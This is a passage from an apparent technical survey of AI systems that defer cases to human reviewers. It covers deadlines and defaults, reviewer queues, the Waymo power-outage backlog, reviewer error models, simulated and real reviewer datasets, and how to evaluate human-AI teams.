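To use the formula, a developer can try several deferral thresholds on past data. For each threshold, the developer estimates $p$ from the classifier's probabilities and uses the formula to get the analyst's two error rates at that $p$, then chooses the threshold with the lowest expected loss. The main difficulty is finding $\gamma$. Even its sign seems to depend on feedback and on what reviewers already believe about the mix, so a value measured in another laboratory could move the threshold in the wrong direction. The developer would have to measure $\gamma$ on the reviewers who will do the work,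 by giving them the same cases in at least two different mixes.

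## Slow answers and full queues

The number of cases a system sends to reviewers also affects how soon they answer. If a fraud analyst blocks a purchase an hour after the goods have left the warehouse, the decision is correct but too late to stop the fraud. Most deferral research leaves out this delay and assumes that the reviewer answers immediately. DeCCaF limits how many cases each analyst takes, but not how long a case waits. Turan's simulated reviewer tires with every review but still answers each case without delay.

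### When nobody answers in time

Every system that defers needs a *default*, the outcome that holds until a reviewer answers. A shop might ship the goods, hold the order or cancel it. Suppose the reviewer answers a deferred case before its deadline with probability $q$ and is wrong on a share $h$ of the cases answered in time. The default is wrong on a share $z$ of the others. Then

$$\text{error on deferred cases}=q\,h+(1-q)\,z$$

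In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI defers 100 and would have got 35 of them wrong. If its own answer is the default, $z$ is 35%. A reviewer who is wrong on 10% of cases and answers 80% of them in time gives

$$0.8\times10\%+0.2\times35\%=15\%$$

The reviewer decides 80 cases and gets 8 wrong. The AI's answer stands on the other 20, and 7 of those are wrong. Adding the 25 errors on the cases the AI kept gives a total of 40, compared with 35 if the reviewer were always on time and 60 if the AI decided every case alone.

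With this default, late answers shrink the benefit of deferring but can't turn it into a loss, because the error rate on deferred cases falls by $q\,(e_D-h)$, where $e_D$ is the AI's own error rate on them. Other defaults are riskier. If customers give up and leave when nobody answers, every unanswered case is a failure and $z$ is 100%. Deferring then reduces errors only if

$$q>\frac{z-e_D}{z-h}=\frac{100\%-35\%}{100\%-10\%}\approx72\%$$

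The formula is probably a little optimistic if $z$ is an average over all the deferred cases. Hard cases tend to take longer, so the AI may do worst on the cases that miss the deadline. If the AI were wrong on half of the 20 unanswered cases, they would add 10 errors instead of 7.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires the system to treat an action as denied if no operator can answer while the action could still be undone without growing losses. Allowing it would remove oversight whenever operators are busy. But if 5 of every 100 commands sent for review are dangerous, denying the unanswered ones is wrong 95% of the time, compared with 5% for allowing them. Denying and allowing do about the same harm if a missed danger is 17.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio that Alves and colleagues used for fraud.

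### How a queue fills up

The share of answers that arrive in time depends on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose a reviewer clears 30 cases an hour, or one every two minutes on average. Cases arrive at random moments and the reviewer takes them in order. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to human review. The average wait before the reviewer starts on a case is

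$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v^2}{2}\cdot s$$

Here $s$ is the average review time, and $\rho$ is the arrival rate divided by the rate at which the reviewer can clear cases. The variability $v$ is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If review times follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption in which most reviews are short and a few are long, then $v$ and the middle factor are both 1.

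At 24 arrivals an hour, $\rho$ is 0.8, so the average wait is $4\times2=8$ minutes, and the two minutes of review bring the time to an answer to 10 minutes. At 28.5 arrivals an hour, an increase of 19%, $\rho$ is 0.95 and the time to an answer is $19\times2+2=40$ minutes, four times as long. At 30 arrivals an hour, the time to an answer has no limit, because the queue keeps growing for as long as cases arrive at that rate.

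In this queue, the chance of an answer within time $t$ is $1-e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$, where $\mu$ is the clearing rate and $\lambda$ is the arrival rate. The table uses a deadline of 16 minutes and the error rates from the example above.

| Cases sent per hour | Average time to an answer | Answered in time ($q$) | Error on deferred cases | Timely answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 minutes | 93% | 11.7% | 18.6 |
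| 24 | 10 minutes | 80% | 15.0% | 19.2 |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 55% | 21.2% | 14.9 |
| 28.5 | 40 minutes | 33% | 26.8% | 9.4 |

Sending 28.5 cases an hour instead of 24 halves the number of timely answers, because the reviewer spends most of each hour on cases whose deadline has passed. Software that removed expired cases from the queue would prevent most of this loss.

*SARC* also models approval requests as a queue with several operators, and calls review ineffective if the *expected* wait exceeds the time in which someone could still undo the action. This test is too lenient, because if the deadline equalled the average time to an answer, 37% of the answers in the queue above would still be late.

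### Driverless cars that ask for help

The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently of one another. That assumption failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and some delayed answers added to the congestion.

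The city's account is more severe. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, which the San Francisco County Transportation Authority published after a public hearing, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One or more cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

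Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If 1,500 cars asked a question at the same moment, each worker would have about 21 to answer. At 30 seconds per answer, the last cars would wait more than ten minutes. This is a rough illustration, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote workers to cars, and not every stalled car was necessarily waiting for an answer.

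The system seems to cope on ordinary days. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said the average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds", and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone replies. But an average over ordinary days doesn't show what happens when every car has the same problem at once.

The harm from waiting also grows with time. A car that pauses at a junction for five seconds causes little trouble, but after ten minutes it is an obstacle, so a single value for $z$ is too simple. In its own letter to the senator, Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, describes a default designed for long delays. If no remote worker responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross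 dark junctions more decisively. In deferral terms, this raises coverage.

Outsiders can't calculate how close these services are to overload. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers step in, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

A quick answer can also be worse than none. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Had the worker not replied, the car might have stayed where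 it was, as it should have. In the formula, faster answers raise the error rate whenever $h$ is larger than $z$.

### Deferring less when the queue is long

A system that can see the queue could send fewer cases when it is long. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best way to do this for a language model that passes questions to a pool of experts. In each round a question may arrive. The system sees how confident the model is in its answer, and either accepts the answer or defers the question. If $B_t$ is the number of questions waiting at the start of round $t$, the queue changes by

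$$B_{t+1}=\max(0,\;B_t+A_t-C_t)$$

where $A_t$ is 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise, and $C_t$ is the number of questions the experts can answer in that round. The queue has a maximum length, and the system can't defer when it is full. The cost of a round depends on the length of the queue and on what the system does with the new question:

$$\text{cost}_t=c_{\text{wait}}\,B_t+\begin{cases}c_{\text{fee}} & \text{if the system defers}\\ c_e & \text{if it accepts a wrong answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

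Here $c_{\text{wait}}$ is the *holding cost* for each waiting question, $c_{\text{fee}}$ is the fee for a deferral, and $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer from the model.

Let $a_j$ be the model's accuracy when its confidence is at level $j$. Accepting such an answer has an expected cost of $c_e(1-a_j)$. Deferring costs the fee plus the expected rise in later costs from making the queue one question longer. If $M_t(b)$ is this total when $b$ questions are waiting, the best policy defers exactly when

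$$a_j<1-\frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}$$

In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 per question for each round of waiting. The experts answer a question in 35% of rounds, and at most eight questions can wait. For the last round, these figures give the threshold exactly, because no later questions remain. If no questions are waiting, the system should defer when the model's accuracy on a question is below 69%. The threshold falls to 44% with three questions waiting and to 9% with seven. With the queue that close to full, the system would accept an answer that has a 90% chance of being wrong.

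The system must also learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. It gets the correct answer only for questions it defers, and only after an expert has dealt with them. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some level, but happens to be right on the first four questions that experts check. A system that relied on the simple average would estimate 100%, accept every such answer from then on and never receive evidence to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues' method, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a cautious lower bound on accuracy. The bound is low when experts have checked few answers, so the system defers more at first. It uses the same bound to calculate the penalty for a longer queue.

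They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, using two small language models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. Each method is scored by its *regret*, which is its total loss over 100,000 questions minus that of the best policy given the true accuracies.

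A more aggressive variant, KL-PBD+, had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set, in some cases as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's. On the mathematics problems, treating the model's confidence as its accuracy was competitive with the learning methods. On the medical questions, its regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, because agreement between answers gave almost no information. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts couldn't answer every question at once, but not when they could.

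All of this is for experts who "always provide the correct answer", so a long queue makes their answers later but never worse. A fixed error rate $h$ is easy to add to the deferral rule. As with a fixed penalty for deferring, the accuracy threshold falls by $h$:

$$a_j<1-h-\frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}$$

With experts who err on 10% of questions, the threshold for an empty queue falls from 69% to 59%. Learning is the harder problem, because the system treats the experts' answers as correct. If the model and the experts are each right on 90% of questions, with unrelated errors and many possible answers, they will agree only about 81% of the time. The system would then underestimate the model's accuracy and defer too much, which lengthens the queue.

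### Posts that go out of date

In content moderation, the value of a review falls as the post ages, because a review can prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, report that Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. In their model, the AI decides at once whether each post stays up or comes down, and that decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. People view a post for a limited time, its lifetime. In every period of that lifetime, a harmful post does damage if it is up, and the platform loses something if a harmless post is down.

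Moderation systems usually send posts for review when the predicted harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds ignore the length of the queue and how much harm varies among posts of the same type. A type that is slightly harmful on average but includes a few terrible posts may deserve review more than a type whose posts are all borderline. Their rule estimates the harm that the AI's best guess would cause in each period and multiplies it by the post's lifetime. It admits the post for review if a weighted version of this product is at least as large as the number of similar posts waiting. So a video likely to attract viewers for a week can join a longer queue than a comment that people will forget within the hour.

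They prove that using only the AI, or sending everything to people, can lead to an average loss that grows in proportion to the longest lifetime, while their rule's excess loss grows only with its square root. They also show that total staffing can mislead. If every post arrives and expires while no reviewers are on duty, there may be enough reviewer hours for every post, but none gets a useful review. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) deals with a related problem by choosing only among the experts available at the time, though in its model nobody has to wait.

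Like Saketos and colleagues, Lykouris and Weng assume that every review is correct. A late answer remains useful in the question-answering model, with a fixed penalty for each round of delay, but gradually becomes worthless in the moderation model.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add an AI whose reliability changes over time. They prove that the best policy sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows, but more when the AI becomes less reliable. These two adjustments conflict when the AI gets worse on many cases at once, as when fraudsters find a new trick. If the combination of arrivals and unreliability passes a certain limit, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing forever. Here too, sending a case to a person incurs a fee and a delay, but no penalty if the person answers wrongly.

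### Hurried reviewers

Reviewers can shorten a queue by working faster, probably at the price of more mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo do join delay with error, for reviewers who check drafts written by an AI. If a reviewer spends a time $r$ on a draft, the chance that an error survives is

$$p(r)=p_\infty+(p_0-p_\infty)\,e^{-\kappa r}$$

The chance of error is $p_0$ without review and falls to $p_\infty$ with unlimited time. The reviewer's skill $\kappa$ determines how quickly it falls, and the first minute of checking removes more errors than the fifth.

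Errors that get past review come back to the same team as repairs, which lengthens the queue. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer checks each draft for half an hour and 15% of drafts need repairs later, so a task takes 0.85 hours on average, including repairs. If a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it, because a few long repairs delay the tasks behind them even though the average task is shorter. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour, at which point a team working by hand is close to overload.

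Bartolucci and Vivo then let reviewers choose which drafts to check. A minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the best policy is to check only drafts whose risk of error exceeds

$$\pi^*=\frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

where $K$ is the cost of an error that gets through and $\theta$ is the price of the reviewer's time, which rises with congestion. In their worked example, risky drafts become more common, the team gets busier, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then wave through drafts with a one-in-four chance of error that they would have checked before. This would look like automation bias to an observer, but here it is a reasonable response to a long queue.

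Their model has no deadline and no default answer. Both can be added to the earlier example, using invented numbers. Suppose 24 cases arrive each hour and the deadline is 16 minutes. If nobody replies by then, the AI's answer stands, and it is wrong on 35% of these cases. Suppose also that the reviewer's error rate follows the formula above, falling from 50% with no time to 5% with unlimited time, and that $\kappa$ is 1.1 per minute, which gives an error rate of 10% at two minutes.

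| Average time per case | Reviewer's error rate ($h$) | Answered in time ($q$) | Error on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20% | almost 100% | 20% |
| 1.5 minutes | 14% | 99% | 14% |
| 1.75 minutes | 12% | 94% | 13% |
| 2 minutes | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| 2.25 minutes | 9% | 51% | 22% |

The team's error rate is lowest when the reviewer takes about 1.75 minutes per case. The reviewer who takes 2.25 minutes is the most accurate in the table, but the team's error rate is higher with that reviewer than with one who takes one minute and errs more than twice as often. A manager who measured only the accuracy of completed reviews would pick the slowest pace.

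The best pace depends on how reviewers' error rate changes with review time, and none of these models estimates that relationship from data on people. The existing evidence is mixed. The English breast-screening experts sped up over a long run of mammograms without finding fewer cancers, whereas the programmers who checked a coding agent's work spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect. Neither result shows the effect of time pressure, because both groups chose their own pace. To measure it, a study would need to have the same reviewers judge comparable cases under several time limits.

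## Where reviewer data come from

A developer needs records of the case, the correct answer and the reviewer's answer to fit any reviewer error model, from a single error rate to a curve of accuracy against review time. It helps if several reviewers have answered the same case. If one analyst gets a purchase wrong, the purchase may have been hard or the analyst careless, but if nine colleagues got it right, the analyst is the likelier cause. The records must also identify the reviewer, since a team average would not show that one analyst is poor at judging gift cards.

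Alves and colleagues could train DeCCaF on one analyst's decision per case, but testing takes more data. A system under test may send a case to anyone on the team, so researchers have to know what every member would have answered. In *FiFAR*, which introduces a dataset of simulated fraud analysts, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) found only two public sets of real people's answers that were suitable for teams of reviewers.

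### Public datasets

Deferral researchers mostly reuse answers that others gathered for different purposes. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected CIFAR-10H to train image classifiers on the full spread of people's answers (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez used galaxy pictures from the Galaxy Zoo project and tweets that crowd workers had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither (*Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, 2021). Hemmer, Thede and colleagues used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with radiologists' answers (*Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, 2023).

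| Dataset | Cases | Who answered | Answers per case | Source of the "true" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photographs | 2,571 crowd workers | about 51 | the original CIFAR-10 label |
| Galaxy Zoo | 10,000 pictures, sampled from 61,577 | volunteers | 30 or more | the most common answer |
| Hate speech tweets | 24,783 tweets | crowd workers | 3 to 5 | the most common answer |
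| NIH chest X-rays | 4,374 images | 22 radiologists | 3 | a panel of three radiologists |

CIFAR-10H has 51 answers per image, enough to show fairly well how often people in general get an image wrong. But each worker saw only 20 images of each class. Someone who is 95% accurate would get about one of those 20 wrong, which is too few errors to show which classes that worker confuses. The dataset also preserves the order of each person's answers, which allowed Mou and colleagues to replay three annotators' answers to test EDA-L2D.

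The photographs are also easy, so people can add little to a good classifier. To deal with this, Dang and colleagues altered the data. They pooled the workers into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and made each expert knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. They also added noise to the photographs they gave the classifier, although the people had judged the clean ones. The experts in that test therefore reflect these design choices more than the behaviour of the crowd workers.

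Keswani and colleagues had 170 crowd workers label 1,471 of the tweets, with about ten answers per tweet. According to Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, this is one of the two datasets suitable for teams, but the average worker labelled only 87 tweets. With so few answers, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about eight points either way, or about 15 points for a class that makes up a third of the tweets.

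The other suitable dataset is the X-rays, which come closest to a working deferral system because trained professionals gave the answers. Each of the 4,374 images has three answers, or about 600 per radiologist on average, though Hemmer, Thede and colleagues could use 2,350 images from the radiologist who had read the most. The answers cover only four findings.

In all four sets, people answered without seeing an AI's suggestion, and no deferral rule chose their cases. Researchers therefore cannot use these answers to model automation bias or how reviewers respond to a lopsided mix of cases.

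### Simulated reviewers

Because answers from real reviewers are scarce, many researchers simulate reviewers instead. A simulated reviewer can answer every case, and its error rates are known exactly, so researchers can check whether a method recovers them. But it makes only the kinds of error that its designer thought of.

The simplest simulation replaces the correct answer with a wrong one at random, with the same probability in every case, so a deferral rule only has to learn one number about the reviewer, the error rate.

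An expert who is perfect on some classes, like the one Mozannar and Sontag simulated, has weaknesses, but very simple ones. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues object that methods tested on such experts never have to learn subtle or varied expertise. The designer of a simulation also decides how useful the expert is. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, simulated ten experts who each knew eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and were always wrong on the other two. They chose eight because a system rarely defers to much weaker experts, while near-perfect ones make the classifier redundant. They also used a small classifier, only 76.3% accurate, because a modern one would have left almost nothing to defer.

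With these experts, the team was 12.7 points more accurate than the classifier alone. When the experts knew five classes, the gain was 4.9 points, and when they knew two, the team was 3.6 points less accurate than the classifier. The gain therefore depends mostly on the settings the researchers picked, and it can't be used to predict what a real team would gain.

Another method is to train a second classifier to simulate the expert. Madras and colleagues did this and gave it extra features to represent the expert's private knowledge. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues avoid this method because two similar algorithms trained on mostly the same features may agree more than a person and an algorithm would. The distorted-photograph experiment of Steyvers and colleagues supports this concern, since two networks' scores were much more closely correlated than a person's and a network's. A simulated reviewer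 of this kind will tend to exaggerate accuracy drag and understate the gains a person could bring.

Language models used as stand-in reviewers probably have the same weakness when the AI is also a language model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B label the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations. They scored the labels by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. Against the majority view of five crowd workers, GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the crowd.

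Some researchers replace the human reviewer with a model. In *Evaluating fine-tuned, embedding-based, and zero-shot models for aspect-based sentiment analysis*, a general-purpose language model takes the human expert's place on uncertain cases in news analysis. This can be a sensible way to combine a cheap model with an expensive one, but the language model's accuracy is not evidence of how well people would do.

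Most of these simulations cover pure deferral. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) is a synthetic benchmark for settings where people see the AI's advice. Its simulated users, who vary in expertise, accept or override an AI in healthcare, cybersecurity and networks of connected devices. Each record includes the AI's confidence, any reason for overriding it, and the outcome. Because Kesgin programmed the users' behaviour, researchers can use the benchmark to test whether an analysis detects a known pattern, but not whether real users show it.

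### FiFAR's fifty fraud analysts

More elaborate simulations let the chance of error depend on the features of the case. FiFAR simulates fifty such reviewers. It uses the same million synthetic bank-account applications that Alves and colleagues later used to test DeCCaF. The goal is to catch as many frauds as possible while wrongly declining at most 5% of genuine applicants. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues trained a model on the first three months of applications, and it caught 57.9% of the frauds in the fourth month at that limit.

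The model's threshold also determines how to weigh the two kinds of error. It declines an application when the estimated chance of fraud is above $t=0.051$. At exactly that chance, declining and accepting should have the same expected cost. If a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm costs $\lambda$, then

$$(1-t)\,\lambda=t,\qquad \lambda=\frac{t}{1-t}\approx0.054$$

One missed fraud therefore counts as much as about 19 false alarms.

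Each analyst's chance of error follows the same feature-dependent formula as for DeCCaF's analysts, and a random draw decides whether the analyst errs on an application. The same analyst can therefore treat two identical applications differently, which is deliberate, because people are inconsistent too. The analysts come in four types with similar average accuracy, and some are less accurate than the model:

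- *Standard* analysts use the model's score and about twelve features, and are on average as unfair to older applicants as the model is.
- *Unfair* analysts are more likely to reject older applicants wrongly.
- *Model-agreeing* analysts lean heavily on the model's score.
- *Sparse* analysts use fewer features.

FiFAR also limits how much work the analysts can do. Applications arrive in batches of 250 or 5,000, and the analysts can take 20% or 50% of each batch. Their individual limits are either equal or vary around the average with a standard deviation of 20%. Either everyone is at work or half the team is absent. In a batch of 250 with 20% deferred and nobody absent, each of the fifty analysts gets one application. Combining these settings with different random draws and teams gives 300 test scenarios. To imitate a real department's records, the training data include only one analyst's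 answer for each application that the model flagged, and none for the others.

The paper compares three ways to assign deferred applications to analysts. The simplest is random assignment. The other two train a model of each analyst's errors and choose the analyst with the lowest expected cost, either one application at a time or for the whole batch. The table gives the range of total costs for each team, measured in missed frauds. The fraud model alone had a cost of 918.

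| Analysts on the team | Random | One at a time | Whole batch together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 746–768 | 773–790 | 765–789 |
| Standard only | 731–742 | 757–782 | 773–788 |
| Unfair only | 712–736 | 708–726 | 682–714 |
| Model-agreeing only | 813–816 | 873–905 | 783–810 |
| Sparse only | 752–766 | 738–770 | 737–755 |

Random assignment worked best for the mixed team and the standard analysts, and whole-batch assignment worked best for the other three teams. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues suggest that the error model had too few frauds to learn from, and that analysts are easier to model when their errors depend mainly on one feature or on only a few. A researcher would have recommended modelling each person's errors after testing only sparse analysts, but would have recommended against it after testing only standard ones.

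FiFAR can't be used to determine which advice is right for a bank, because the researchers based its simulated analysts on general findings about human decisions, not on any real analyst's record. Their formula also lets each feature either raise or lower the chance of an error, but not both, which they warn can exaggerate bias against a group. They recommend using real people's answers when they are available.

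### Learning a reviewer from a few answers

If real answers are expensive, a method that needs only a few of them may be better than a simulation. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues fill in the missing answers in three steps:

1. They train an image model on the correct labels. It converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers.
2. They train a small predictor on these numbers and the reviewer's few answers. It predicts only whether the reviewer will be right or wrong on an image. It also learns from images that the reviewer never saw, because whenever it is confident about a slightly altered copy of an image, training pushes it to give the same verdict on a heavily altered copy.
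3. The predictor fills in the missing answers. If it expects the reviewer to be right, it enters the correct label, and otherwise it enters a random wrong one.

Any deferral method can then train on the completed set. With six real answers per class, three deferral methods reached about 99% of the accuracy they had when they trained on every answer. For the X-rays, six per class meant twelve answers from one radiologist.

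However, twelve answers probably didn't reveal where the radiologist was weak. The researchers scored the predictor mainly on how often the radiologist was right when it predicted a right answer. It scored 92.3 out of 100 after 8 answers and 92.0 after 500, and the score after 8 answers was the same in all five runs. A predictor that had learned only that this radiologist is usually right would show the same pattern. For these X-rays, the deferral methods may have needed little more than the radiologist's overall accuracy.

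Filling in answers can also affect fairness. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues found no systematic increase in bias, but the differences in accuracy between age groups grew by 0.8 to 2.6 points, depending on the deferral method.

Ramgolam and colleagues extend the approach to a whole team with a single model that reads a sample of each person's past decisions. With 100 answers per expert, the team reached about 89% on CIFAR-10. The method needs a starting sample in which each expert is always right or always wrong on a given kind of case. The simulated experts meet this condition by design, but a radiologist who misses one cancer and catches the next similar one does not.

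New staff are a harder problem, because there may be no record of their decisions when the system is trained. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, make the deferral rule depend on who is on duty. If $E$ is the reviewer currently available, the system defers when

$$P(M=Y\mid X=x,\,E)\;\ge\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid X=x)$$

The system learns about $E$ from a small set of that person's recent decisions on cases with known answers. For instance, a radiologist could diagnose some old cases before a shift. A neural network summarises these decisions and gives more weight to those that resemble the current case, so a doctor who is weak overall can still receive the cases they judge well.

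In a small simulation, three reviewers were right on 1%, 80% and 95% of cases, and the classifier could do no better than guess on one group of cases. A rule fitted to the average reviewer deferred the same cases whoever was on duty, which was too many for the worst reviewer and too few for the best. A rule that adapted to each reviewer deferred nothing to the worst and the whole difficult group to the best. When it had no past decisions to use, the system decided nearly 99% of cases itself.

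Tailor and colleagues tested only simulated reviewers, and the advantage shrank as those reviewers became more alike, so the benefit to a hospital would depend on how much its radiologists differ. A warm-up also tests people when they are fresh, on a mix of cases the developer chose. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that the same people might answer differently once the deferred cases arrive.

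### What a live system can't observe

A deployed system collects reviewers' answers only on the cases it defers, as Leitão and colleagues noted. Whether anyone later learns if an answer was right can also depend on the answer itself. If an analyst approves a fraudulent purchase, the cardholder will probably complain, but if the analyst blocks a genuine one, the customer may shop elsewhere without complaining.

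Suppose 1,000 deferred purchases, half of them fraudulent, go to an analyst who misses 30% of frauds and blocks 10% of genuine purchases. The bank later learns of the 150 missed frauds but not of the 50 genuine purchases that were blocked. If it counts every blocked purchase as a correct decision, it will record an error rate of 15% instead of the true 20%. An analyst who blocked everything would have no recorded errors, and a deferral rule trained on that record would send this analyst more cases.

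The randomly chosen cases that Alves and colleagues suggest giving each analyst can also correct for the cases a system doesn't defer. If the system sends case $i$ to the reviewer with probability $\pi_i$, and someone checks every answer, an unbiased estimate of the reviewer's error rate over all $N$ cases is

$$\hat h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}}\frac{\mathbb{1}[m_i\neq y_i]}{\pi_i}$$

A case that the system always defers counts once, while a case that it would normally keep but defers with 2% probability counts 50 times, because it also represents 49 similar cases that nobody reviewed. If $\pi_i$ is zero for the kept cases, as under a fixed threshold, no weighting can recover the reviewer's error rate on them.

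The estimate is also noisy. If the AI normally keeps 900 of 1,000 cases, about 18 of those 900 go to the reviewer, and one mistake among the 18 raises the estimated error rate by more than five percentage points. The checks cost money too, especially for blocked purchases, where someone would have to contact the customer.

### When the correct answer is another person's opinion

Checking a reviewer requires a correct answer, which in many datasets is itself a human judgement. Okati and colleagues took the most common vote on each tweet or galaxy as the truth, then simulated the reviewer by drawing one of those same votes at random. When there are two possible answers, this reviewer has at least a 50% chance of being right on every item, because the majority is right by definition. The simulation therefore can't include items that most people get wrong, which is where accuracy drag is most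 harmful.

The shared votes also raise the reviewer's score. If three workers guessed at random among the three tweet categories, each would be right a third of the time, but a vote drawn from the three would match their most common answer 63% of the time. With 30 people guessing between two kinds of galaxy, the match rate would be 57% instead of 50%. Comparing each person with the majority of the others removes this advantage, but it penalises a good reviewer when the others are wrong.

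Labels also depend on how researchers ask for them. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), 917 people labelled tweets from the same hate speech collection under five versions of the task. In one version, annotators judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language. The researchers trained separate models on the labels from each version and found that the task design affected the models' performance.

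The problem is worse when the people who set the true labels have already seen the AI's answer. Schroeder and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. Five workers labelled each conversation excerpt, and a label counted as true if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, and others saw no suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions.

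| Model | F1 against labels people made alone | F1 against labels people made with that model's suggestions in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, and only the labels treated as truth changed. That change would also affect an analyst's conclusions about the conversations. People working alone found that speakers had based vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while people shown GPT-4's suggestions found this in 19.

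Some of the new labels may have been better than the old ones. The workers agreed only weakly or moderately on these subjective themes, and a suggestion could have reminded them of a label they had overlooked. But the higher score is not evidence of this, because it would also have risen if people had copied the models' mistakes. The workers were not specialists, and experts might have resisted the suggestions more.

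The same circularity can affect the records of an approval system. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, the reviewer who catches 17% of its errors and rejects 0.1% of its right answers will reject about 0.9% of all its answers. A company that treated the reviewed answers as correct would record an AI error rate of 0.9% and a reviewer error rate of zero, although more than 4% of the final answers would be wrong. To measure either rate, the company would need a random sample of the same cases judged by people who had seen neither the AI's answer nor the reviewer's.

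## Evaluating the whole team

The ranking of two AI systems can depend on how often the human reviewer errs on the cases they defer. Suppose systems A and B each handle the same 1,000 cases. A defers 100 and gets 25 of the other 900 wrong. B defers 250 and gets 15 of the other 750 wrong. B has higher conditional accuracy (98.0% versus 97.2%), and with an oracle reviewer its team also makes fewer errors (15 versus 25). But if the reviewer gets 12% of the deferred cases wrong, A's team makes fewer errors (37 versus 45).

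If $h$ is the reviewer's error rate, A's team makes $25+100h$ errors and B's makes $15+250h$. The two are equal at $h=10/150$, or 6.7%.

| Reviewer's error rate on deferred cases | Errors with A | Errors with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (oracle) | 25 | 15 |
| 5% | 30 | 27.5 |
| 6.7% | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| 12% | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 45 | 65 |

The table uses the same reviewer error rate for both systems, although B's larger deferred set probably contains easier cases. If B's 250 cases include all of A's 100, and the reviewer answers those 100 the same way under either system, those cases don't affect the comparison. B then does better if the reviewer gets fewer than 10 of the other 150 wrong. A developer choosing between these systems needs to know how reviewers perform on those 150 cases, and a study of the hardest 100 would not help.

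### Designing the evaluation

The evaluation needs a sample of cases in the proportions that the system will meet in use, with independently established correct answers.

The developer then needs baselines. Suppose that, working alone on the 1,000 cases, A's AI would get 60 wrong, B's AI 70 and the reviewer 80. Another baseline is random deferral, in which the system sends the reviewer the same number of cases as before but picks them at random.

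| | Errors with A | Errors with B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60 | 70 |
| Reviewer alone | 80 | 80 |
| Random deferral of the same number of cases | 62 | 72.5 |
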